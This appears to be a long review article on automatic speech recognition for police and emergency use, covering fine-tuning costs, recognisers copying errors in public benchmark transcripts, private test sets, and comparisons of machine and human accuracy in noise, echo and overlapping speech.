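Tay and colleagues' results on regional Chinese accents fit well with the idea that recognisers do better on speech that matches their training data. Six of the seven recognisers had error rates between 37.9% and 62.5%, while Qwen2-Audio had 7.5%. On accented English, Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven, at 6.8%. A general difference in accuracy would not produce that reversal. Tay and colleagues think the likely cause is that Qwen2-Audio's training data covered more kinds of Chinese speech.

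Likhomanenko and colleagues make the best case for fine-tuning among these studies. They took the model trained on five public collections, trained it further on small amounts of transcribed video, and compared it with a model trained only on 5,000 hours of video.

| Training data | Clean videos | Noisy videos | Hardest videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections, about 4,500 hours | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
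| The same, plus 10 minutes of video | 15.5% | 21.6% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus 1 hour of video | 14.0% | 19.2% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus 10 hours of video | 12.6% | 17.8% | 27.2% |
| The same, plus 100 hours of video | 12.4% | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| Video only, 5,000 hours | 14.6% | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Fine-tuning on one hour of matching audio roughly closed the gap with the specialist model, and ten hours beat it. Another 90 hours improved the result by less than half a point. This is a large improvement from little data, and fine-tuning has also cut errors sharply on police and air traffic control radio. But the specialist model itself transcribed the hardest videos poorly. Even 100 hours of fine-tuning left more than a quarter of the words wrong, and training on matching audio can't restore sound that is missing from the recording.

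### What retraining costs

The main burden of retraining is transcribing the recordings. At the Linguistic Data Consortium's most careful standard, ten hours of recordings would need at least 300 hours of work, or nearly two months for one full-time transcriber. Faster transcription takes less labour but puts more mistakes into the training data. Even professionals disagree about roughly a quarter of the words on radio, so the recogniser would learn from doubtful examples. Finding enough speech also takes effort. Only about a quarter of Szymański and colleagues' 8.5 hours of customer calls was speech.

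Written text is a cheaper source. Meng and colleagues adapt a recogniser without any new audio by subtracting its old prior and adding one learned from text in the new field:

score = log P(words | sound) + a × log P_new(words) − b × log P_old(words)

The weights a and b set how strongly each prior counts. On audiobooks, which were outside the recognisers' training data, subtracting the old prior and adding the new one gave up to 15.5% fewer errors than only adding the new one. A police department could build the new prior from street names, unit numbers and written incident logs. That would help with vocabulary, but a network can't learn from text what a distorted voice sounds like.

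Engineers can also simulate bad audio. Xie and colleagues made 2.4 million training clips by adding noise, echo, dropouts and other damage to clean speech, then used them to retrain Qwen3-ASR. Its error rate at 0 dB fell from 24.0% to 19.8%, and its average over three noisy collections fell from 7.9% to 6.7%. Retraining also made the model somewhat less accurate on clean speech, so they added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model.

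Side effects like this are one reason Radford and colleagues argue against fine-tuning for every new setting. They want recognisers that work reliably as released. Fine-tuning can teach a network quirks of one dataset that raise its score there but do not help elsewhere. They cite an image recogniser whose accuracy rose by 9.2% on the photographs it was tuned for but did not improve on average across seven other sets.

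A recogniser that works only on a police department's own channel may be enough for that department as long as the channel stays the same. New radios, new codes or a neighbouring district's traffic could bring back the mismatch, and the department would need fresh transcripts to check whether it had.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of parity, sceptics and advocates of retraining give different answers to these questions:

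- Do rising leaderboard scores come from better listening, or partly from fitting the tests, for instance by copying mistakes in their reference transcripts?
- As noise, echo and distance increase, do machines lose accuracy faster than human listeners?
- How much of the error on police and air traffic control radio can fine-tuning remove, and how much transcribed audio does that take?
- Do shouting and fear make speech harder to recognise even when the line is good?
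- Do results from ordinary telephone calls apply to emergency calls and ambulance work?
- Does a lower word error rate mean fewer of the mistakes that would change what a dispatcher or officer does?

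## Whether high leaderboard scores reflect listening or fitting the test

Speakers in the European Parliament often begin with "Thank you, Mr President". The reference transcripts in VoxPopuli, a public test built from those speeches, regularly leave out the "Thank you". When they do, scoring software counts two errors against a recogniser that correctly writes the words. In an audit of 11 open recognisers, the six with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli left out "Thank you" almost every time.

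Lebryk and colleagues, in their August 2026 audit, use "benchmark optimisation" to mean gains on a public test that come from the test's peculiarities and not from better transcription. They work at Hume AI, which sells voice AI and has a commercial interest in how people rank such systems, but they have released their code. Their three tests all use places where the sound doesn't justify the exact wording of the reference transcript. A recogniser that keeps matching the reference there must be getting the wording from something other than the sound.

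### Copying mistakes in the reference

The team examined 1,113 errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts, spread across 745 clips. Each had been flagged because four recognisers agreed on a different wording. The reference had a wrong word in 586 cases, such as "position" where the speaker said "role", a missing word in 441 and an extra word in 86. The team then counted how often each of the 11 recognisers reproduced these errors.

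| Recogniser | Errors copied, VoxPopuli | Human-checked errors copied | Errors copied, June 2026 debates | VoxPopuli with unrelated speech appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 41% | 15% | 5% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 39% | 17% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 38% | 19% | 5% |
| Parakeet v2 | 18% | 38% | 12% | 6% |
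| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 8% | 7% | 2% |

The first six had error rates of 5.4 to 5.8% on VoxPopuli. The other five had error rates of 6.5% or more, and none copied more than 10% of the errors.

The method could favour the four recognisers that flagged the errors (Qwen3-ASR, Moonshine, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio), so the team scored each of them only on errors that the other three had flagged. Whisper took no part in the flagging and copied least. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, had people correct part of VoxPopuli for *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), and these corrections split the recognisers into the same two groups. Copying rates are higher on the human list for every recogniser, possibly because it includes many formatting changes that the four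 recognisers had not flagged.

The "Thank you" clips make it unlikely that recognisers write the wrong word because they misheard the speaker, as the original transcriber did. When the team cut each clip down to its opening words, Parakeet wrote the thanks every time, Cohere 94% of the time, Canary-Qwen, Phi-4 and Higgs 83%, and Granite 67%. Given the whole clip, Higgs wrote the thanks 6% of the time and the other five never did. When Phi-4 translated the whole clips into Spanish, 61% of its translations included the thanks that its English transcripts had left out.

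### Silenced numbers and switched spellings

The team also silenced every mention of a number in a clip, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the recogniser still wrote it. Numbers suit this test because the surrounding words rarely reveal them. The team added a margin of 120 milliseconds to the silence in case the software had misjudged where the word began or ended.

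Cohere Transcribe restored 27% of the silenced VoxPopuli numbers, Higgs 15%, Canary-Qwen 14% and Granite 10%. If the models had been guessing from the surrounding words, they should have done worse on the numbers hardest to guess, but on the hardest two-thirds, Cohere's rate rose to 36% and Canary-Qwen's to 24%. Moonshine restored none of the numbers in that group.

To separate the effect of the recording from that of the language prior, Lebryk and colleagues calculated what they call audio lift:

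lift = [log P(number | recording) − log P(number | silence)] / characters in the number

A positive lift means the rest of the recording made the silenced number more probable than the text alone did. Cohere's lift averaged 1.52 on the original recordings and 0.54 when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. The original recordings therefore made the right number about 2.7 times as probable per character as the synthetic voice did. Whisper's lift rose with the synthetic voice, from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech doesn't lower the measure by itself.

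The silenced numbers are weaker evidence than the copied errors. Cohere's rate fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when the numbers came from new parliamentary recordings, but every other recogniser was below 10% on both sets.

The remaining test concerns spelling. VoxPopuli transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister", so a recogniser can match both only by picking up which collection a clip comes from. Lebryk and colleagues measured how often each recogniser matched the spelling used in each collection and took the lower of the two figures as its score. A recogniser that always writes "Mr" scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores 50% at most. Six of the 11 scored significantly above 50%. Eight scored above 50% on pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", where both spellings occur within LibriSpeech.

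Switching spellings doesn't harm readers, and some of it may be reasonable. Old novels print "any one", and a recogniser could learn to associate that spelling with old-fashioned prose. In an earlier audit from the same company, Ayllon and colleagues called spelling switches a broader but less severe form of optimisation. They also found that different tests flagged different recognisers, so passing one test doesn't rule out optimisation.

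### What sets the copying off

Lebryk and colleagues tested whether the high-copying recognisers had simply learned that parliamentary transcripts omit courtesies, in which case they would copy just as much on any recent debate. They used recordings from June 2026, made after all 11 recognisers had finished training, and prepared the clips as VoxPopuli's makers had. The new references contained the same kinds of error. The six high-copying recognisers copied 14.5% of the errors on average, down from 22%, while the other five went up from 5% to 11%. The difference between the groups shrank from 17 points to 4, although Phi-4 copied as much as before.

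The copying depends on how the recording sounds. It persisted when synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices read the correct text, but weakened in many recognisers when a generic voice read the same words. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a clip nearly stopped the copying in every high-copying recogniser except Granite, while adding eight seconds of another VoxPopuli speaker made no difference. Adding VoxPopuli audio to the end of synthetic clips of the new speakers' voices, which had caused little copying, raised copying by 4 to 10 points in five of the six recognisers, compared with adding other speech.

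The team then measured how VoxPopuli audio shifts the encoder's output and removed that shift at a single layer. Copying fell by 82 to 92% in Cohere, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. On the clips with flagged errors, error rates rose against the original references but fell by 25 to 40% against the corrected ones, so copying had improved the recognisers' scores while making their transcripts less accurate.

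Only narrow conditions trigger the copying, and outside the test these recognisers mostly write what people say. The copying inflates their scores, so part of their lead on VoxPopuli will not carry over to other audio, but it does not show that they would do worse on a police channel than a recogniser that copies less.

Nobody outside the companies knows how the recognisers came to copy the errors. Shared speakers don't explain it. In the widely used public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training part, but the high-copying recognisers copied 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the rest. Developers may have trained on the test itself, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Lebryk and colleagues also note that most of the high-copying recognisers were trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR was trained on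 40 million. VoxPopuli's own training recordings could make up a larger share of a smaller collection and so affect the recogniser more.

### How many points the copying is worth

Because the flagged errors cover about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words, a recogniser that copies 30% of them instead of 10% gains roughly

0.03 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.006, or 0.6 points of word error rate.

The gap between the two groups of recognisers on VoxPopuli starts at 0.7 points (5.8% against 6.5%), so copying could account for most of it. This rough estimate assumes that each copied error saves exactly one counted error, and it uses 30%, which only Cohere reached. With the group averages, 22% and 5%, the gain is 0.5 points. The estimate could also be too low, because human checkers may find more wrong words than the four recognisers flagged.

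VoxPopuli is one of eight tests in the leaderboard's main English average, so a 0.6-point change on it moves the average by less than 0.1 points. That could change the order at the top, where 0.05 points separated first and second place in March 2026, but it explains very little of Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper large-v3. Fitting of this kind would explain the whole lead only if it gained Cohere an average of about two points across the eight tests, and Lebryk and colleagues measured copied errors on only one of them.

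### Test sentences in the training data

Recognisers with language-model decoders can also learn test sentences from written text, before any training on speech. The books read in LibriSpeech are in the public domain, and many sentences in Common Voice come from Wikipedia. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a large public text collection for training language models, and found 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test sentences, and nearly a third of Common Voice's.

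To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of language models from scratch. One model in each pair had 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences mixed into its training text. The models trained with the books gave those sentences higher probabilities, and adding more training text did not reduce this difference. The researchers then built recognisers on the larger models. On clean audiobooks, the error rate for the leaked sentences was 3.94% without the books in the training text and 3.50% with them. But the error rate for sentences that had not leaked fell almost as much, from 3.96% to 3.61%. On the harder audiobooks, the error rate for the leaked sentences rose slightly.

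Leaked text alone therefore seems to add little to a recogniser's score. However, the experiment used language models far smaller than the largest in use. Bigger models memorised more, and a model trained on the books twice favoured their sentences more strongly.

Training on the test recordings together with their transcripts has a much larger effect. Akeret (2026) did this deliberately in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*. Whisper's error rate on a Swiss German test fell from 25.7% to 13.9% after training on that same test, and Phi-4's reached 3.9%. Training on 1,367 hours of other Swiss German speech had left Whisper at 25.6%. The Whisper scores come from only 200 clips, and the task is partly translation, because the speakers use dialect and the references are in Standard German. Many wordings are therefore correct, so a model can gain more by copying the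 references' style than it could in English transcription.

A system can also fit a test without cheating. Akeret points to a Swiss group that reached 12.1% on its own test without training on any of the test sentences. Much of the training data came from the same researchers as the test and followed the same transcription conventions.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a high score reflects listening or fitting the test. *PazaBench* (2026), a test of speech recognisers on African languages, warns that undisclosed training data may overlap with public tests and advises readers to treat its scores as relative. But even a relative ranking is unreliable if only some of the systems trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in written tests. Some language models could reproduce whole questions and answers, and the ranking changed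 when those items earned no credit.

Srivastav and colleagues, who run the Open ASR Leaderboard, accept that they can't rule out such training. They rely on several tests, so that a suspiciously good score on one stands out, and on a test whose licence forbids commercial use. The licence helps only if companies respect it, and comparing tests won't expose a recogniser fitted to all of them.

### Correcting old tests and adding noise to them

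In February 2026 Artificial Analysis released corrected references for 628 VoxPopuli clips and six company earnings calls. Scored against these, average error rates fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on the earnings calls, much more than the tenths of a point that separate leading systems. Whisper large-v3, which copies very few errors, improved by 5.1 points on VoxPopuli. Google's Chirp 2 was the only system to get worse, by 1.4 points. A recogniser that had been copying errors in the old references would also score worse, but one odd score doesn't prove that Chirp 2 had been copying them.

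The company found so many mistakes in another collection, meetings recorded with a distant microphone, that it dropped the collection. The corrected references are public, so developers can now fit their systems to those too.

Researchers who want a harder test often add noise or echo to an old one, as Radford and colleagues did when they mixed pub noise into audiobooks. The new test keeps the old voices and the old reference transcripts, including all their mistakes. When Lebryk and colleagues added noise to VoxPopuli at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, overall error rates barely changed. Cohere still reproduced 29% of the reference errors, and Granite and Phi-4 also continued to reproduce them, so these models would keep their unearned advantage on the noisy version.

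Canary-Qwen's copying fell from 22% to 3%. By the same rough arithmetic as before, this drop would add nearly 0.6 points to its error rate, and anyone comparing the clean and noisy scores would attribute the increase to the noise. A noisy copy of a public test can therefore make one recogniser seem more robust to noise than it is and another seem less robust.

### Private tests

Keeping the recordings secret avoids most of these problems. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced 11 private sets, totalling about 30 hours, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. They contain read and conversational English in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face runs the recognisers itself and publishes only combined scores, so that developers can't target one supplier's recordings at a time. *The Open ASR Leaderboard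 Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes a later addition of Indian English and Hindi whose public and private parts share no speakers.

Appen (2026) reports that Granite Speech 4.1 and Cohere Transcribe led the public average, but the larger version of Qwen3-ASR led on the private sets with 8.46%, ahead of recognisers from AssemblyAI and Zoom. This is consistent with the audit, which found high copying in Granite and Cohere but not in the smaller Qwen3-ASR. But a system can also fall in the ranking because it handles accents or conversation badly, and the private sets contain more of both than some of the public ones. When Hugging Face combined the public and private scores, Granite dropped only from first place to second.

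Appen sells private data, so it has an interest in presenting the change as proof that such data matters. Both suppliers also sell training recordings to companies that build recognisers. Hugging Face asked the suppliers not to pass on the test sets, but concedes that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a customer's score. Hugging Face leaves the private sets out of the default average, so the ranking most visitors see is still based only on public tests.

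Artificial Analysis keeps a private set of 469 recordings of people reading requests to voice assistants and similar material. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on it, and AssemblyAI's Universal 3 Pro had 2.3%. So the best systems are very accurate on clear speech that they can't have been fitted to. But about 70% of the recordings come from quiet rooms, and all of them are scripted.

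### How to find out how much progress is real

The most direct check would be to run older and newer recognisers on recordings made after all of them had finished training. The recordings should resemble those in the old tests, and several careful people should check the reference transcripts. If Cohere led Whisper by as much on the new recordings as on the old ones, the lead would reflect better transcription of that kind of speech. Any drop in that lead would measure how much of it came from fitting the test. The June 2026 debates could be used for parliamentary speech once people had corrected their reference transcripts, and meetings, earnings calls and the other tests would need the same check.

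Finding the cause would require a developer to train the same network twice, once with VoxPopuli's training recordings and once without. If the copying disappeared in the second version, the cause would be ordinary training data rather than the test itself. Developers could settle part of the question sooner by publishing what they trained on.

On current evidence, most of the improvement since Whisper large-v3 is probably real for ordinary speech, because the measured copying is too small to account for it. Differences of a few tenths of a point between leading systems are a poor basis for choosing one. A police department or emergency call centre can avoid the problem by testing recognisers on its own recordings, if it has never published them or given them to a vendor.

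## Background noise, echo and distance: machines compared with human listeners

On short recordings with background noise, the best recognisers now make fewer mistakes than ordinary listeners. In echoing rooms, people were still clearly more accurate than Whisper, at least in German. When two people talk at once, whether machines or people do better depends on the system and on whether the listeners are hearing their native language.

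### What each disturbance does to the sound

Steady noise, such as a fan or an engine at constant speed, adds roughly the same energy to the spectrogram at every moment. Loud vowels still stand out, but weak consonants such as "f" and "th" disappear. Because the noise hardly changes, a recogniser can estimate it during pauses in speech and compensate for it.

A competing voice is much harder to remove than steady noise. It occupies the same frequencies as the target voice and rises and falls at the same rate of a few syllables per second, so a filter that removes one also damages the other. A recogniser may also transcribe the wrong person perfectly, and every word of that then counts as an error. In a large crowd the voices blur into something closer to steady noise, so one or two nearby talkers can cause more errors than fifty distant ones.

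Reverberation is the sound that reaches the microphone after bouncing off walls, floor and ceiling. The recording is a sum of delayed copies of the speech, plus the noise:

recording(t) = Σ over delays d of h(d) × speech(t − d) + noise(t)

Here h(d) is the strength of the copy that arrives after a delay d. If the echoes take half a second to die away, each sound spills into the next 50 columns of a spectrogram with one column every 10 milliseconds. A loud vowel then masks the quiet consonant after it. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the echo gets louder too.

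Distance makes both problems worse. The sound that travels straight from mouth to microphone loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes and the noise in the room stay about as loud. Moving a microphone from 50 centimetres to 4 metres away is three doublings, or 18 dB, which cuts a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to 2 dB. When noise and echo occur together, the echo also fills the short lulls in the noise when a listener might have caught a word.

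A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and louder than the right ear, which helps people in a room follow one voice among several. A telephone or radio removes this advantage because a single microphone mixes everything into one channel, for both the person at the other end and the machine.

### Sentences in noise

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper. The tests used pub noise and speech-shaped noise (a static hiss with the same balance of frequencies as speech) at several signal-to-noise ratios. In some recordings the speaker wore a face mask. The listeners beat wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Whisper. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners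 in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well.

The sentences came without context, and the earlier words in each gave little clue to the later ones. Whisper is therefore unlikely to have outperformed the listeners mainly by guessing. But the listeners also could not use the contextual knowledge that normally helps people make sense of bad audio.

Whisper and the listeners also failed differently. Listeners tended to write down the fragments they had caught, which would show a dispatcher that something was missing. Whisper tended to write a complete sentence and fill the gaps with wrong information. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) reports a similar difference. Whisper, one of four recognisers tested on people speaking a second language, was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially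 in heavier noise.

A newer paper, *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), gives error rates for both machines and human listeners. Twenty people transcribed recordings that averaged 11 seconds, with the speech between 2.5 dB weaker and 10 dB stronger than the noise. They could pause and replay the recordings. The researchers also ran the noisy recordings through five noise-removal programs. The last column below is for the program that left the speech easiest to recognise overall.

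| | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Parakeet v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Whisper base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% |

Noise lowered the listeners' accuracy by 9.5 points and Parakeet's by only 2. The best recognisers on this test therefore lost less accuracy than people did, contrary to the sceptics' claim that machines lose it faster. The claim does hold for wav2vec 2.0, which made fewer errors than the listeners on clean speech but twice as many in noise.

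The listeners set a fairly low standard. They came from "diverse backgrounds" and got nearly 5% of the words wrong even on clean recordings, so typing or unfamiliar English may explain some of their errors. The scoring also helped the recognisers by capping the error rate for each recording at 100%. Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and its worst uncapped error rate was above 2,000%. The cap gives a fairer picture of typical accuracy, but a user would still have to deal with the repetitive transcript.

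The human listeners and all the Whisper and Parakeet models did worse after noise removal, and only the two weaker recognisers did better. de Oliveira and colleagues think the modern systems probably did worse because they were trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on speech distorted by noise removal. A police department that owns noise-removal software should therefore test its recogniser with the software switched off.

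### Echo, and the speech reception threshold

Hearing clinics measure how well a person copes with noise by finding the speech reception threshold (SRT), the signal-to-noise ratio at which the person recognises half the words. A lower threshold is better. If a listener has an SRT of −6 dB and a recogniser has one of −2 dB, the recogniser needs the speech to be 4 dB stronger than the listener does to recognise half the words in the same noise.

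Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, applied this measure to several sizes of Whisper, with sentences that clinics use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable American English sentences without echo, the largest model did about as well as a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German. In reverberant rooms, where they tested only German, its threshold was at least 5.9 dB worse than that of human listeners, so the speech had to be almost four times as powerful for Whisper to get half the words.

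Xie and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 got 34.7% of the words wrong at 0 dB, 12.6% at 5 dB and 3.9% at 10 dB on NOIZEUS, a set of English sentences with added noise. Each 5 dB improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio cut the errors by roughly two-thirds.

Much of the gap in rooms may come from the language rather than the echo. If Whisper does 4.9 dB worse in German than in English in a room, as it does without echo, only about 1 dB of the 5.9 dB gap would remain for English. Hoffner and colleagues make a similar adjustment for speech without echo and estimate that the same model could beat people with normal hearing in American English. That estimate seems to conflict with their finding of mild hearing loss, but the finding concerns unpredictable sentences, and the estimate may assume easier ones. The listeners could probably also use both ears to separate the speech from noise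 coming from another direction, whereas Whisper takes a single channel. They would lose that advantage over a telephone.

### Two or more voices

The most careful comparison on competing voices, *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy, 2025), tests understanding rather than transcription. It mixed two three-minute stories at equal strength, one read by a man and one by a woman. Forty listeners and six AI models were told which voice to follow, then answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The listeners were native speakers of Hindi or Kannada, with English as their second language.

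| Correct answers about the voice to follow | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 72.5% | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 85.8% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |

The listeners beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro in their native languages, but most of the models beat them in English, their second language. An experiment that recruits second-language listeners can therefore make machines look better than people, even when native listeners might have beaten the machines.

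The models were also poor at ignoring the other voice. Gemini answered about 82% of the questions about the story it had been told to ignore, compared with 45 to 60% for the human listeners. Kankanala and colleagues call this superhuman. It is useful to someone who wants a record of everything in a recording, but a fault for someone who wants only the caller's words and not the television behind them.

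Ordinary recognisers are not told which speaker to follow, and they do far worse on mixed voices. According to the *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-ASR had error rates between 69% and 161% on four tests in which only one speaker's words counted. Rates above 100% would be expected from a system that transcribes every speaker. Xiaomi's own recogniser was trained on large amounts of mixed speech and is given a sample of the voice it should follow. On AliMeeting, a collection of Chinese meetings recorded from a distance, its error rate was 20.6%, against 27.5% for the best earlier system of that kind and 39.6% for Qwen3-ASR. An emergency call centre could take such a sample from the caller's first clear sentence, if there is one.

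Errors also rise with smaller amounts of overlapping speech. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) found that in two-person conversations recorded with smart glasses, the average share of wrong characters rose from 8.6% when people overlapped for less than 5% of the time to 14.2% when they overlapped for more than 15%.

In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), nine volunteers correctly repeated a target voice's sentence 92% of the time when the sounds varied in position, while a recogniser did far worse on the same set of puzzles. The puzzles were chosen because people find such tasks easy, and nine volunteers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

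### Meetings and crowded rooms

The CHiME challenges, a long-running series of competitions in transcribing speech from everyday surroundings, use real recordings that combine distance, echo and overlapping speech. *Recent trends in distant conversational speech recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the seventh and eighth rounds. On NOTSOFAR-1, a set of office meetings, the best systems had an error rate of around 11%, on a measure that also counts words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. Even teams that combined several large systems, using a great deal of computing power, still found it hard to transcribe spontaneous speech accurately in difficult rooms.

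Their review also found that a language model could summarise the meetings about equally well from the best transcripts and from some with error rates above 50%. So a good summary is poor evidence of a good transcript. For example, a summary can leave out a house number that the recogniser got wrong, even though a dispatcher would need the correct number.

The ninth round had much more overlapping speech. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes 150 sessions in which up to eight people sat around a table and held up to four conversations at once. A camera in the middle, half a metre to two metres from the speakers, recorded them all through its built-in microphone. Audio-only systems had error rates above 100%. An off-the-shelf system that also read lips reached 55.4%, and further training on recordings from the same collection lowered that to 49.9%.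 Most of the remaining errors were added words. By March 2026, a team in the competition had reached 31.4% on the same development recordings by improving lip-reading, isolating each speaker's voice and combining several systems.

Most of this progress depends on video of the speakers' faces, which a recogniser on a telephone line or radio channel doesn't have. The competition also has no human score for the table microphone, because the transcribers worked from recordings made with small microphones clipped near each person's mouth.

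### Noise in ordinary online video

Speech Robust Bench and the CHiME challenges already covered noisy or corrupted speech, but Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI wanted accents, emotion, background sound and conversation in one evaluation, RW-Voice-EQ. They ran 40 recognisers from 16 organisations on about 17 hours of English. Apart from the emotional speech, the material was:

| Part | Source | Size |
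|---|---|---|
| Accents | online video, 23 accents | 230 clips, about 1 hour |
| Background sound | online video | 315 clips with noise, 145 with music, about 40 minutes in all |
| Conversation | two-person conversations recorded by Hume | 14,142 segments, 15.4 hours |

At least three people corrected a machine-made transcript of each clip, and the team then resolved their disagreements. The transcripts are private, but the videos are public, so training data drawn from online audio may include some of them. Starting from a machine-made transcript could also favour the recogniser that produced it, if the correctors left doubtful words unchanged.

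ElevenLabs' Scribe had the lowest average error rate, 6.72%, followed among the open models by Qwen3-ASR with 7.43%. Background noise caused by far the most trouble:

| Condition | Top ten systems | Median system |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.63–3.96% | 4.84% |
| Noise | 12.46–19.51% | 20.45% |
| Conversation | 6.45–8.76% | 9.64% |

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, had an error rate of 7.3% with background music and 57.2% with background noise. The music was mostly instrumental, while the noise included crowds and restaurants, and Ayllon and colleagues conclude that recognisers can separate speech from music but not from other speech. This agrees with the acoustics, but the two groups of clips also contain different people saying different things. People often add music to a video after recording the voice close to a good microphone, whereas clips with restaurant noise are usually filmed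 on location, so some of the gap may come from distance and echo. There was also only about half an hour of noisy speech, so a few very bad clips could change the scores.

Scribe had the lowest error rates on accents and background sound but came third on conversation, behind Qwen3-ASR (6.45%) and Google's Chirp 3 (7.05%). Ayllon and colleagues suggest that a strong language model helps with the false starts and loose grammar of spontaneous talk. Hume recorded each speaker on a separate channel, which is probably why the error rates were much lower than for meetings recorded from across a room.

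The largest accent difference was between native and other speakers. The top ten systems had error rates of 4.4 to 7.0% on native English and 6.6 to 13.0% on the English of countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people speak it as a second language. The gap between the two groups was 2.2 points for Scribe and 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. For an emergency line in a city with many immigrants, a system's gap could matter more than its overall rank.

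Nobody measured how well a new human transcriber would do on these clips, so the results show which conditions are hard for machines, but not whether people would find the same clips as hard.

### Training on simulated damage

Xie and colleagues built Mega-ASR by retraining Qwen3-ASR on 2.4 million damaged clips to prepare it for several problems at once. They simulated seven kinds of damage: noise, distance, obstruction, echo, recording faults, electronic distortion and dropouts. They then combined two to five of these in 54 plausible ways, such as a distant voice with echo in a church. Training began with mildly damaged clips and moved on to worse ones, up to an error rate of 70%, beyond which training became unstable.

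| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-4, spoken in noisy places | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| VOiCES, room 1 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| VOiCES, room 3 | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| VOiCES, room 4 | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| NOIZEUS, 5 dB | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| NOIZEUS, 10 dB | 3.4% | 2.8% |

For VOiCES, researchers played clean speech through loudspeakers in real rooms and recorded it with microphones placed around the rooms. The retrained model made about a fifth fewer errors in the two difficult rooms but hardly any fewer in the easy one. On the hardest recordings it got 45.7% of the words wrong, compared with 54.0% for the best earlier system, but a transcript with that many errors would still be nearly useless to a dispatcher.

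The VOiCES results are better evidence than the NOIZEUS ones, because Xie and colleagues partly tuned their model to NOIZEUS. They used its 0 dB results to compare four ways of setting how severely to damage the training audio. They also report at least 30% fewer errors than strong competing models on audio with combined damage, but their own test for this covers the same seven kinds of damage as the training data, and 3,500 of its 5,000 clips are synthetic.

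When the error rate was below about 30%, the recogniser mostly confused single words. Above that, it began to drop whole stretches of speech or write sentences unrelated to the audio. If this holds for other systems, a slightly worse signal can change the kind of mistake a user has to look for.

### Can simulated noise replace recorded noise?

To simulate a noisy recording, engineers usually add noise to clean speech after scaling it to the level they want:

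mixture = speech + g × noise, where g = (speech level / noise level) × 10^(−SNR/20)

At an SNR of 20 dB, for example, the noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. The noise can be recorded or simulated by a computer.

In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) tested whether simulated background noise is good enough for training. Their simulator matches the average frequency balance of a real place, then adds slow changes in loudness, sudden knocks and snatches of background chatter. They trained Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, on 50 hours of English speech with different kinds of added noise. The task was to translate the speech into Hindi, so the error rates are much higher than in transcription.

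| Noise added in training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| White noise | 62.7% | 44.7% |
| Recorded noise from 12 places | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| Simulated noise | 55.5% | 42.2% |

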